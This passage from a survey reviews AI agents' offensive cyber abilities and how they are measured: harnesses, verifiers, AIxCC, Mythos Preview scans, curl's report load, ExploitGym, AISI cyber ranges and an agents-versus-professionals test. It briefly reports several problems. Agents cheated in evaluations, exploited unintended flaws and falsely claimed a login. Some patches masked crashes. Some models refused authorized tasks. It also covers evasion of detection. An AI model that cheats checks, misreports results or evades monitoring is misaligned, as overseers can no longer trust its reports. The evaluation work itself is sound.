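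The support a harness gives the model can matter much more. When Fang's group took away the website agent's documents and detailed instructions, GPT-4's success rate over five attempts fell from 73 to 13 percent. Happe and colleagues measured a similar effect, with published code, on 12 virtual machines that each had one flaw. GPT-4-Turbo gained root access on 33 percent of them when the harness passed it the raw history of commands and outputs. When the model instead rewrote a short list of known facts after every command, it succeeded on 66 percent, and hints about where to look raised that to 83 percent. The largest effect in the survey comes from Incalmo, a system for attacking whole networks in which the model plans and specialised components execute. Incalmo succeeded in 37 of 40 simulated networks, while the best single agent succeeded in 3.

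A better model can help just as much. In the second look, replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 in the same simple harness raised the number of tasks solved from 9 to 19, while adding an evaluator and a planner to GPT-5 left it at 19. In Fang's website experiment, replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 raised the score from 1 site to 11.

Changing either the model or the harness could double a score or more, and neither accounts for a fixed share of the progress. The model had to be good enough to use feedback before any harness helped much, as the open models' scores of zero in 2024 show. After that, a harness helped most when it supplied something the model lacked, such as background documents, a reliable record of the test or a browser. Adding agents to supervise a capable model mostly made it cheaper to run and more consistent. The harness still matters with newer models, since GPT-5.2 did much better in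 PentestGPT v2 than with a plain shell.

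## How an agent checks that the goal has been reached

The agent that repaired `page_count` stopped when three tests passed. Those tests were its verifier, so any mistake they could not detect would have stayed in the finished program. Weak verifiers do the most damage on hard tasks. If a check accepts any wrong answers, an agent that keeps trying until the check passes will eventually pass it with a wrong answer.

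Suppose a check accepts every correct solution and 5 percent of the wrong ones. If half of the agent's attempts are correct, about 5 percent of the solutions that pass are wrong. If only one attempt in twenty is correct, 5 percent of attempts are correct and pass, while 4.75 percent (0.95 × 0.05) are wrong and pass, so nearly half of the accepted solutions are wrong. Retrying makes the agent more likely to end up with a solution that passes, but does not make that solution more likely to be correct. A check that is good enough for easy tasks can therefore be nearly useless for difficult ones, even if the agent never tries to cheat it.

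### Flags and test suites

Checking the flag in a capture-the-flag task takes almost no effort. Nobody can guess a long random string, so a match is close to proof that the agent obtained the flag. Most of the effort goes into building the practice system.

A matching flag does not show how the agent got it. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 100 papers, points out that success on the final task does not establish whether the agent used its evidence faithfully or stayed within scope. The attack may also fail elsewhere. The simulated networks described in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the UK's AI Security Institute could not tell from success there whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

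A test suite shows that a program gives the expected results on the inputs the test writers thought of. It takes time to write and to run. Developers mostly test that a program does what its users want, so a program with a serious vulnerability can still pass. Tests can also reject correct repairs, as OpenAI found when it audited SWE-bench Verified.

### Crashes and memory errors

Memory errors in C and C++ programs have an unusually good verifier. These programs manage memory directly, and a mistake can make them read or write outside the space reserved for a piece of data, which attackers can sometimes exploit to take over the program. AddressSanitizer, a free tool, adds checks during compilation that stop the program with a detailed report at the first invalid access. The checks roughly halve the program's speed. If an agent reports a memory error, the harness can run this version of the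 program on the agent's input and see whether the checks stop it.

A reproducible crash proves that the error exists and that this input triggers it, but not that an attacker could deliver the input or use it to do more than stop the program. The method also misses every flaw that involves no invalid memory access, such as a website that shows one customer's invoices to another. It works very well for the flaws it can detect. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, report that Anthropic had sent Firefox's developers 112 errors found by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and that all 112 were real.

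Big Sleep, an agent built by Google's vulnerability researchers at Project Zero and by Google DeepMind, was an early example of the approach. In 2024 the team gave it recent changes to SQLite, a widely used database program, and asked it to look for related flaws that remained. It found a memory error and produced an input that crashed the program. SQLite's developers fixed the error on the day Google reported it, before it reached an official release. Google then tried to find the same error by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. Fuzzing did not find it in 150 hours of processor time. In August 2025 Google announced 20 more vulnerabilities that the agent had found and reproduced by itself, though a human expert checked each report before Google sent it. Google's announcements did not include the number of false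 leads or the cost.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran a competition from 2023 to 2025 for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. Seven of 42 teams reached the final. Their systems ran for about 143 hours on 53 challenges based on real open-source software in C and Java, and each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language models. The organisers wrote most of the planted flaws by hand so that models could not recall them from training data.

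*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the final, describes how the scoring rewarded useful work. An input that triggered a flaw earned up to 2 points, a patch up to 6, and a correct verdict on a warning from a code-scanning tool up to 1. Inaccurate submissions reduced a team's score for the challenge, by 6 percent if half of its submissions were right and by 13 percent if 40 percent were. Without the 16.3 points it lost for inaccuracy, Theori would have beaten Trail of Bits to second place, which paid $1.5 million more than third.

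According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and supplied 11 patches for them. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws, 12 of them patched.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* specifies that this is the cost of one successful submission of any type, and several teams could succeed on the same flaw. The seven teams spent $359,000 in all, $82,000 of it on language models. The total comes to about $6,600 for each of the 54 planted flaws they found. That is too high an estimate for a single system, since several teams spent money finding the same flaws, but too low for a commercial service because it excludes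 the cost of the engineers who built the systems.

Fuzzing, rather than language models, accounted for some of the discoveries. In a separate laboratory test, Zhang and colleagues triggered 34 of the 63 flaws, mostly in C programs, by fuzzing alone. The competing systems triggered 22 others. Fuzzing had often missed these because the input had to follow a strict file format or satisfy a condition that random changes rarely meet.

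Even the crash check could miss valid flaws. One flaw appeared only on the second run of the same input, so systems that ran the input once discarded a valid finding. The organisers repeated each input 100 times by default. Another flaw was an arithmetic error that AddressSanitizer does not detect, and only Trail of Bits' system used the right checker. Systems also had trouble counting distinct flaws. Several merged five errors in one long function as duplicates because they differed only in their line numbers, and another system generated more than 1,200 crashing inputs for a single flaw before it ran out of resources.

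### Patches that only stop the crash

To check a patch, the harness rebuilds the program, runs the crashing input again and then runs the project's own tests. If everything passes, the patch stops that particular crash and the tested features still work. This takes little computing for most projects, though the largest program in the final took about eight minutes to build.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much these checks miss. They gave two agents the crashing inputs for all 63 planted flaws, and two people then reviewed every patch that passed.

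| Agent | Flaws with a patch that passed the automatic checks | Flaws with a patch that reviewers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53 | 33 |
| A small agent specialised in patching | 57 | 31 |

Between 38 and 46 percent of the apparent successes were wrong. The specialised agent did better on the automatic checks but correctly repaired fewer flaws.

Some patches treated the symptom and not the cause. For example, when a program got stuck in an endless loop, an agent limited the number of repetitions. Other patches fixed one route to the error but not the rest, or changed what the program did. A patch to an image library stopped the crash but produced wrong colours at the edges of pictures, which no test covered. Another patch introduced a memory leak. Both agents ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Newer models probably do better, but the tests would be no more likely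 to detect their faulty patches.

A system can catch some of these mistakes by fuzzing the patched program for a few minutes, trying several crashing inputs instead of one, or asking a second model to criticise the patch. The teams in the final that used such checks generally submitted more accurate patches. Accuracy ranged from 23 percent to 100 percent, and the team that reached 100 percent had filtered its patches strictly and submitted relatively few.

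A human reviewer can judge whether the patch does what the program's developers would want, which none of the automatic checks can determine. But reviewers overlook things, disagree with each other, and are expensive. The language models in this experiment cost $341 in total, while the human review took two person-weeks.

### Mythos Preview

Anthropic used a much simpler design with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026 and at first gave only to selected organisations. Carlini and colleagues ran Claude Code in an isolated container with a project and its source code, and asked it in one paragraph to find a vulnerability. A model first rated each of the project's files from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain one. Separate agents then took one file each, starting with the most promising, so that they did not all find the same flaw. Each agent looked for possible vulnerabilities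 in the code, ran the program to test them, and returned either a report with an input that reproduced the problem or a statement that it had found nothing. A final agent reviewed each report and filtered out trivial problems. For the most serious findings, human contractors checked the report before Anthropic sent it to the software's maintainers.

About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines remotely. The run that found it cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues note that this number makes sense only in hindsight, since nobody could have known which run would succeed. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a video-processing library, cost around $10,000 and found a 16-year-old memory error that years of fuzzing had missed, though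 the error would be hard to exploit.

By late May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported 23,019 suspected vulnerabilities in open-source projects. The model rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, had assessed 1,752 of these and judged 1,587 to be real, so 9.4 percent were false reports. That rate is low for findings of this kind, but well above the zero that Anthropic reported for memory errors confirmed by a crash.

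The model was less reliable on severity. The reviewers confirmed 1,094 of the 1,752, or 62 percent, as high or critical. In April, Carlini and colleagues had reported that contractors agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89 percent of 198 cases. The April sample was smaller and may have had a different mix of findings, so the 62 percent figure from May is safer to rely on. Anthropic used it to estimate that the 6,202 findings contain nearly 3,900 flaws of high or critical severity. This estimate assumes that the 4,450 findings nobody had yet assessed resemble the 1,752 that were reviewed.

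Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic withholds the details of unpatched flaws. In April it published cryptographic fingerprints of some reports. When it releases one of those reports, anyone can check the text against its fingerprint to confirm that Anthropic had the finding in April. Outsiders can't tell from the fingerprints how many other findings were false.

### When real flaws are rare

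A false-report rate of 9 percent is manageable, but it applies to findings that had already passed several checks. Without those checks, the rate is much higher. In a hypothetical example, a scanner examines 10,000 functions in a mature program, and 10 of the functions contain a vulnerability. The scanner detects 90 percent of the vulnerable functions and raises a false alarm on 2 percent of the sound ones.

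It correctly reports 9 of the 10 vulnerable functions. It also reports 2 percent of the other 9,990, which is about 200. The maintainers receive 209 reports, and only 4.3 percent of them are genuine. In general, if a fraction p of the functions are vulnerable, the scanner detects a fraction d of those and wrongly flags a fraction f of the rest, then

share of reports that are genuine = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

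With p = 0.001, the second term in the denominator dominates unless f is very small. A perfect detection rate would add only one genuine report, but cutting the false alarm rate from 2 percent to 0.1 percent would leave about 10 false alarms, and nearly half of the reports would be genuine.

If three people each spend an hour on every report, the 209 reports take 627 hours, or about 70 hours for every real flaw. If the scanner may report only flaws it can reproduce, and this rule removes 99 percent of the false alarms but also a third of the real findings, the maintainers get 6 genuine reports and 2 false ones, and spend 4 hours per real flaw. Missing three real vulnerabilities is a serious loss, but a team without 600 spare hours would probably never have reached them.

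### curl before and after

Something close to the first case happened to curl, a program and library for transferring data over the internet that runs on billions of devices. *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025), written by curl's founder and leader, describes the situation in July 2025. Seven people, most of them part-time, handled the project's security reports, which had arrived at a rate of about two a week that year. Roughly 20 percent were "AI slop", fluent accounts of flaws that did not exist, and only about 5 percent of all reports described a genuine vulnerability.

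Each report occupied three or four people for between half an hour and three hours. At 20 reports per genuine flaw, the team spent between 30 and 240 person-hours per flaw, and some members had only three hours a week for curl. AI was only part of the problem, since most of the invalid reports were not recognisably machine-written. Lowering a reporter's reputation score on the submission site did little, because people could open new accounts. The project stopped paying rewards for reports at the end of January 2026. In a talk that winter, described in *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), Stenberg also credited AI tools with finding flaws that other tools had missed.

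The reports changed within weeks. Stenberg (2026) wrote in April that slop was no longer a problem, that reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, and that 15 to 16 percent described confirmed vulnerabilities. Nearly all reporters now used AI. Many reports included a working demonstration of the problem, which used to be one of the hardest parts of a reporter's job. The end of the rewards may have driven away some careless reporters. But maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they saw the same trend, so better models and harnesses are more likely to be the main cause.

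Two scans with Anthropic's tools show where the remaining errors lie.

| Scan of curl | Claimed vulnerabilities | Confirmed | Ordinary bugs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 5 | 36 | 4 |

The Mythos scan found no memory errors in curl, so its agents could not use a crash to confirm a finding. They checked each finding by rereading the source code, and labelled all five as confirmed. Three of the five were limitations that curl's documentation already described. The November scan, by a service that Anthropic runs for open-source projects, supplied inputs that reproduced the problems, and 41 of its 45 findings were real defects. But reproducing a problem shows only that the program misbehaves. The maintainers must still judge whether the misbehaviour endangers anyone. Curl's maintainers had recently become stricter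 about this, so the 11 percent that Stenberg reports for the November scan is not directly comparable with the spring figure. The suggested fix for one finding would have created the vulnerability that the finding described.

Maintainers cannot ignore such reports, even though most are trivial. A researcher at Anthropic used the same service to find one of curl's worst flaws in years, and Stenberg (2026) announced that the project would move its October release earlier to fix it and 21 less serious flaws.

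### Patching becomes the bottleneck

By late 2026, the curl project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, as many as its reward programme had produced from 2019 to mid-2025 (Stenberg, 2026). For each one, somebody has to reproduce the problem, judge its severity, write a fix, work out which versions are affected and publish an advisory. By early summer, the team was receiving more than one report a day. It refused all vulnerability reports in July to rest, which Stenberg called possibly the project's best decision in a long while. Since 26 October, curl has handled flaws of low and medium severity in public so that more people can help, although this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit them.

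The same congestion appears in Anthropic's figures. By 22 May, according to the company's count as repeated in a Cloud Security Alliance note, it had disclosed 1,596 findings to 281 projects and could confirm patches for 97. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found it suspicious that almost nothing had been patched and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it. The low number may be partly because only about 7 percent of the 23,019 suspected flaws had reached a maintainer, since people had to check them first, and many of those disclosures were only weeks old. Still, Schneier is right that nobody outside the company can confirm this without the data. Anthropic named the human capacity to assess, report and patch flaws as the limit, and said that some maintainers had asked it to slow its disclosures down.

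A company can search for defects faster by paying for more agents, and a machine can confirm the memory errors they find. Patching does not scale in the same way. An agent can write a patch in minutes, but automatic checks accept too many wrong ones, so someone who knows the program still has to decide whether each patch is right. The November scan of curl included many suggested patches. A few were almost exactly what the project needed, but more often a maintainer had to work through a long report and write the fix. When Stenberg described the scan, 11 of the reported defects were still open.

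A patch protects only the people who install it. In early 2026, Stenberg found a copy of curl from November 2016 on nuget, Microsoft's site for sharing software packages. People were still downloading it almost a thousand times a week, although it had 64 known vulnerabilities and the curl project had published fixes for all of them.

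## How offensive skill is measured

Counting confirmed flaws in a program such as curl shows what a tool achieved there, but it is a poor way to compare models because maintainers fix the flaws, so the next model searches different code. Evaluators instead give every model the same tasks. Small exercises are cheap to repeat and easy to grade, but they leave out much of what makes an attack difficult. A simulated company network includes more of these difficulties, but one attempt can last more than a day and cost hundreds of dollars, so evaluators may have only ten or twelve runs.

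### Capture-the-flag sets

Cybench, a widely used set, has 40 capture-the-flag tasks. Because they come from competitions, evaluators can compare a model with the time the first human team needed for each task. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) lists scores from late 2025. With a harness called CyAgent, OpenAI's o3-mini solved 22.5 percent of the tasks, GPT-5 solved 45.9 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55 percent. A set this small can't separate models of similar ability. If a model's true success rate is 50 percent, its score on 40 tasks will typically be off by about 8 percentage points through chance alone.

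The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, has its own suite of such tasks, graded from technical non-expert to expert. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert tasks. A year later, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 percent of its attempts at them. According to The Decoder, the leading models have all fully solved the easiest tasks since at least February 2026, so those tasks no longer distinguish between them.

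A model that fails the easy tasks is unlikely to carry out a real attack, so these task sets were informative while scores were low. High scores are harder to interpret because the tasks are narrow, and an attacker also has to choose among many possible targets and combine findings.

### Time horizons

Results on many tasks of different lengths can also yield a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability. The length is the time a human expert would need, not the time the model takes. Evaluators assign an expert time to every task, have the model attempt each one, and fit a logistic curve to the results. The curve gives the probability of success on a task that takes an expert time t:

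P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here h is the 50 percent horizon, because P is one half when t equals h, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fitted values of h and b are those that make the observed successes and failures most probable. The odds of success, P / (1 − P), equal (h / t)^b, so when b is 1, a task twice as long has half the odds of success.

The 80 percent horizon is the task length t at which P is 0.8. The odds are then 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so (h / t)^b = 4 and t = h / 4^(1/b). If h is 64 minutes, the 80 percent horizon is 16 minutes when b is 1 and 32 minutes when b is 2. With b at 1, the model would succeed on 94 percent of 4-minute tasks but only 20 percent of tasks that take an expert a little over four hours. METR found that 50 percent horizons for software tasks were four to six times as long as 80 percent horizons, which corresponds to a b between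 about 0.8 and 1.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 an 80 percent horizon of 16 minutes. The figure applies to tasks like those in AISI's suite, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. It does not mean that the model can do most jobs that take a security expert 16 minutes, because models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly.

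In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. This raises the growth in a year from about 2.8 times to about 5.9 times. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. METR's results on a different set of tasks, in software, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months, which supports AISI's later estimate.

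The time-horizon measurement is weakest for the longest tasks. Only six tasks in the suite would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. AISI has few human timings for these six. Across the whole suite, it timed people on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. A few long tasks that happen to suit models, or a few poor estimates, could therefore shift the horizon considerably.

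Mythos Preview solved all six long tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. Results like these put a lower bound on a model's horizon but barely limit how long it could be. With b at 2, a model with a 50-hour horizon would succeed on about 95 percent of 12-hour tasks, and one with a 500-hour horizon on more than 99.9 percent, so either could get perfect scores on six tasks. AISI's token limit lowers scores enough to fit a curve. Without it, models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon.

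AISI's 4.7-month estimate of the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out one model at a time, so it does not depend heavily on any single model. This check does not make up for the shortage of long tasks, because it varies only the models.

In July 2026 AISI found that two freely downloadable models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, that lag is about one to one and a half doublings.

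### Vulnerabilities in real software

Competition organisers design their tasks to be solvable. CyberGym instead uses 1,507 known flaws from real open-source programs, and for each one the agent must write an input that triggers it.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) starts where CyberGym stops. It gives the agent a program's source code, a description of a flaw and an input that triggers it. The agent must turn these into an exploit that runs code with unauthorized privileges. Of the 898 tasks, 520 involve ordinary programs, 185 involve V8 (the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript) and 193 involve the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system).

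To succeed, the agent must capture a flag stored out of its reach, and the environment generates a new flag each time. Capturing the flag is not enough, because the agent might have used an easier flaw than the intended one or copied a published exploit. A second agent, the judge, therefore reads the record of the run and decides whether the exploit used the intended flaw. This precaution matters because AISI has found cheating in all of its own cyber evaluations. Two people independently checked 58 of the runs. A judge based on GPT-5.5 agreed with them on all 58, and one based on Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56.

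In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues allowed two hours per task and switched off common protections in the target software. They then repeated the successful tasks with the protections on. One of these protections places code and data at random memory addresses so that an attacker cannot predict where they are.

| Model | Flags captured | Exploits of the intended flaw | Successes repeated with protections on |
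|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |

The protections stopped most of the exploits, including all of those by the four weakest models, but Mythos Preview still succeeded on 45 tasks, or 5 percent of the full set. That probably underestimates its ability, because the researchers did not retry tasks it had failed without protections, and it might have solved some of them on a second attempt.

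The official score is the number of exploits that used the intended flaw. This makes the comparison fairer and suits a maintainer who wants to know how dangerous a particular flaw is. The total number of flags captured is arguably more relevant for judging the danger from an attacker. GPT-5.5 captured 90 flags without using the intended flaw, often because it had noticed a more useful one nearby. In a few cases, the agent decided that the given flaw was unusable and searched the program for another.

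Some of the 898 flaws may be impossible to exploit, so the highest achievable score is unknown. Models can also fail for reasons other than lack of ability. Opus 4.7 did worse than the older Opus 4.6 partly because it often judged a flaw unexploitable and stopped early, and GPT-5.4 declined 36 tasks on safety grounds. The researchers had removed the companies' filters under special access programmes, but the models' training to refuse remained.

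Scores have since risen. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 42.4 percent on ExploitGym, compared with 17 percent for Mythos Preview in the original experiment, though the two runs may have used different settings. The article also reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, another test of exploitation, but 39 percent on a version rebuilt from vulnerabilities from the previous three months. The model is less likely to have memorised recent flaws, which may explain part of the difference, but those flaws may also be harder to exploit.

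FrontierCyber, a test by the security company Irregular, gives the agent a current piece of software or hardware and an objective that the evaluators can verify. The agent is not given a flaw to exploit, and nobody has planted one or worked out a route to the objective beforehand. Some tasks require the agent to discover a zero-day. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a study with OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34.

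| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on the easy ones than at any other level except elite. The predicted difficulty levels, which are guesses when nobody has solved a task before, are therefore a poor guide to how hard a task is for a model.

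Finding a previously unknown flaw is strong evidence of skill because the model cannot have memorised it. GPT-6 Astra found a memory error in the latest version of a widely used database program and wrote an exploit that let it run commands on the server. It also took control of a process in a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, so a real attacker would have needed a second flaw. On an up-to-date phone, it found that an app with permission only to read text messages could also change or delete them. Irregular is withholding the details while the makers fix the flaws, so outsiders can't yet check the findings.

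### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

An exploit is usually one step in a longer attack. To test whether agents can connect the steps, evaluators use simulated networks called cyber ranges. AISI's first two ranges were The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company network, and Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The Last Ones has about 20 computers in four sections. The agent starts with no login details and must work its way to a protected database.

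In April 2026, AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete *The Last Ones*, a 32-step attack scenario. An earlier AISI paper, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, estimates 14 hours. It compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens per run, GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. The best single run at any token budget completed 22 steps, or 69 percent. Those steps represent only about 6 of the estimated 14 hours of expert work, so counting steps overstates how much of the attack an agent has finished.

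Larger budgets raised the scores, and AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run in the results below.

| Model | When AISI published the result | Complete attacks on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | none, 16 steps on average |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 3 of 10, 22 steps on average |
| GPT-5.5 | between 28 April and 5 May 2026 | 2 of 10 |
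| GPT-5.5 | later in May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | later in May 2026 | 6 of 10 |

AISI's later post does not explain why the count for GPT-5.5 changed from two to three. The difference is too small to matter, because a model with a true success rate of 25 percent would succeed exactly twice in 28 percent of such ten-run tests and exactly three times in 25 percent. Even the rise from three to six for Mythos Preview could be partly chance.

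Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack, provides better evidence that the newer version of Mythos Preview was stronger. The models in AISI's earlier paper never completed more than three steps. The first version of Mythos Preview also failed to finish, but it got stuck in the office part of the network, so the failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. The newer version completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Both versions have the same product name, so anyone comparing scores needs to know which checkpoint (a saved stage of training) the evaluator tested.

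AISI had planted weaknesses in these ranges for the agent to find. Complete attacks on The Last Ones therefore showed that a model could compromise a small, weakly defended network once it had a way in, but not how well it would do on a network where nobody had prepared a route.

### Zero Energy

AISI's next published range result, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), describes a network with stronger security and no planted attack route. The network, Zero Energy, imitates that of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design.

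*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) summarises the technical report. The network has separate domains for the company's offices, for administration and for research. Its defences include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators and software that automatically looks for attacks on individual machines. The agent started on a computer connected to the network but without login details. Its only instruction was to gain administrative control of the research domain.

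| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes out of twelve are much stronger evidence of reliability than three out of ten. A model that succeeded only 78 percent of the time would succeed in all twelve runs about one time in twenty.

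AISI was more surprised by how both Astra models worked than by the count. The models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen agents do this in its earlier ranges, where known techniques could be enough. Human testers work in a similar way when published methods fail.

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the result shows the models' ability rather than what a member of the public could get them to do. Several features of the network also made the attack easier. A configuration error let the agents reach internal systems that AISI had meant to be inaccessible at the start. The agents had no login details but were effectively in the position of an intruder who had already broken in. AISI had also turned off a Windows protection for stored login details because it did not work well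 in the simulation, and the machines lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.

The next version will test the two stages separately, with one starting point outside the network and one inside. Until AISI runs it, the result is strong evidence that these models can take over a well-protected network from within, but much weaker evidence that they can break into one from outside. AISI has so far published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, so the results don't show how these models compare with Anthropic's or Google's.

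### Ten professionals and a live network

Lin and colleagues compared agents with ten security professionals on a large university's computer science network, which had about 8,000 machines. A simulation can't show how the two compare on a network that wasn't built for testing. Each professional was paid $2,000 and asked to work for at least ten hours. The professionals and the agents all used the same type of machine.

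The researchers also built an agent system called ARTEMIS. A supervising model divides the work among sub-agents and gives each one instructions written for its task. Up to eight sub-agents ran at once. A separate component checks each finding before ARTEMIS submits it. The system keeps notes and summarises its progress between sessions so that it can work for many hours. The researchers tested one version that ran entirely on GPT-5, and another that used several models as supervisors and Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents. They ran both for 16 hours but scored only the first ten hours.

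Each finding earned points for how difficult it was to detect and exploit, plus 1 to 8 points for its severity. Participants that confirmed a flaw without exploiting it earned slightly fewer difficulty points. The table shows selected rankings among the 15 participants that reported findings.

| Place | Participant | Findings submitted | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
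| 2 | ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| 3 | Second-best professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| 13 | Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| 14 | CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 23.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

Three other agents reported nothing. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, and Incalmo stalled while it was still exploring the network.

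The better version of ARTEMIS came second under the scoring formula, and its rank changed little on other measures. It came third by number of valid findings, second by severity and third by technical difficulty. But each version ran only once, and the researchers acknowledge that the sample was too small for statistical tests. A different group of ten professionals might have produced a different ranking.

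The clearest difference between people and agents was in false reports. The ten professionals submitted 71 findings in total, of which 69 were valid. The two versions of ARTEMIS submitted 22, of which 15 were valid, even though a component had checked them first. In one case, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password when the server had sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have noticed immediately.

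ARTEMIS could not operate graphical programs, and it missed a serious flaw that eight of the ten professionals found through a graphical interface. The same limitation helped it exploit an old server that the professionals gave up on because their browsers would not open the page. It could also investigate several leads at once, whereas one professional noticed a vulnerable server and never returned to it.

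The abstract compares $18 an hour for "certain ARTEMIS variants" with $60 for a professional, but the $18 figure is for the GPT-5 version, which came seventh. The version that came second, nearly matching the best professional, cost $59 an hour. Neither figure includes pay for the researcher who watched the agent at all times and could stop it, or for the university employee who monitored the network. With their pay included, the second-place version would have cost more per hour than a professional.

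The study also shows that a capture-the-flag set can miss differences between harnesses. On Cybench, GPT-5 scored 48.6 percent in ARTEMIS and 45.9 percent in CyAgent, a difference of about one task. On the university network, the same model scored 53.2 points in ARTEMIS and 19.4 in CyAgent. Planning, notes and parallel work make little difference in a short exercise on one machine, but they mattered a great deal on a network of thousands of machines. All the models in the study date from 2025, so its ranking is an outdated measure of what agents can do, but the comparison of harnesses is still useful.

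### Defences without defenders

The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. Zero Energy had automatic protection but no security team to investigate an alarm, disconnect a machine or change a password. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower had neither. These tests therefore did not penalize an agent for conspicuous actions as long as it reached the goal.

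Even occasional detection could substantially lower an agent's success rate. If an agent had a 5 percent chance of being noticed and removed at each of 32 steps, it would finish only about 19 percent of its attacks, even if it made no mistakes. Real chances of detection vary widely between steps and between companies, some of which have nobody watching at night. A 15-hour run also gives defenders more time to react than a five-hour one.

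Irregular measured the ability to avoid detection separately, in a set of 22 short challenges. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every attempt at simulated network attacks and vulnerability research, compared with 94 and 85 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The evasion score barely changed, rising from 51 to 52 percent. On ten longer scenarios that require planning and recovery from failures, the average success rate rose from 27 to 59 percent.

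Irregular also reports that GPT-6 Astra did not successfully attack any fully hardened target. This can be true alongside AISI's apparently conflicting result for the same model on Zero Energy, a hardened network. "Hardened" has no fixed meaning, and Zero Energy had a configuration error, missing updates and one protection turned off. The two evaluators also set different goals.
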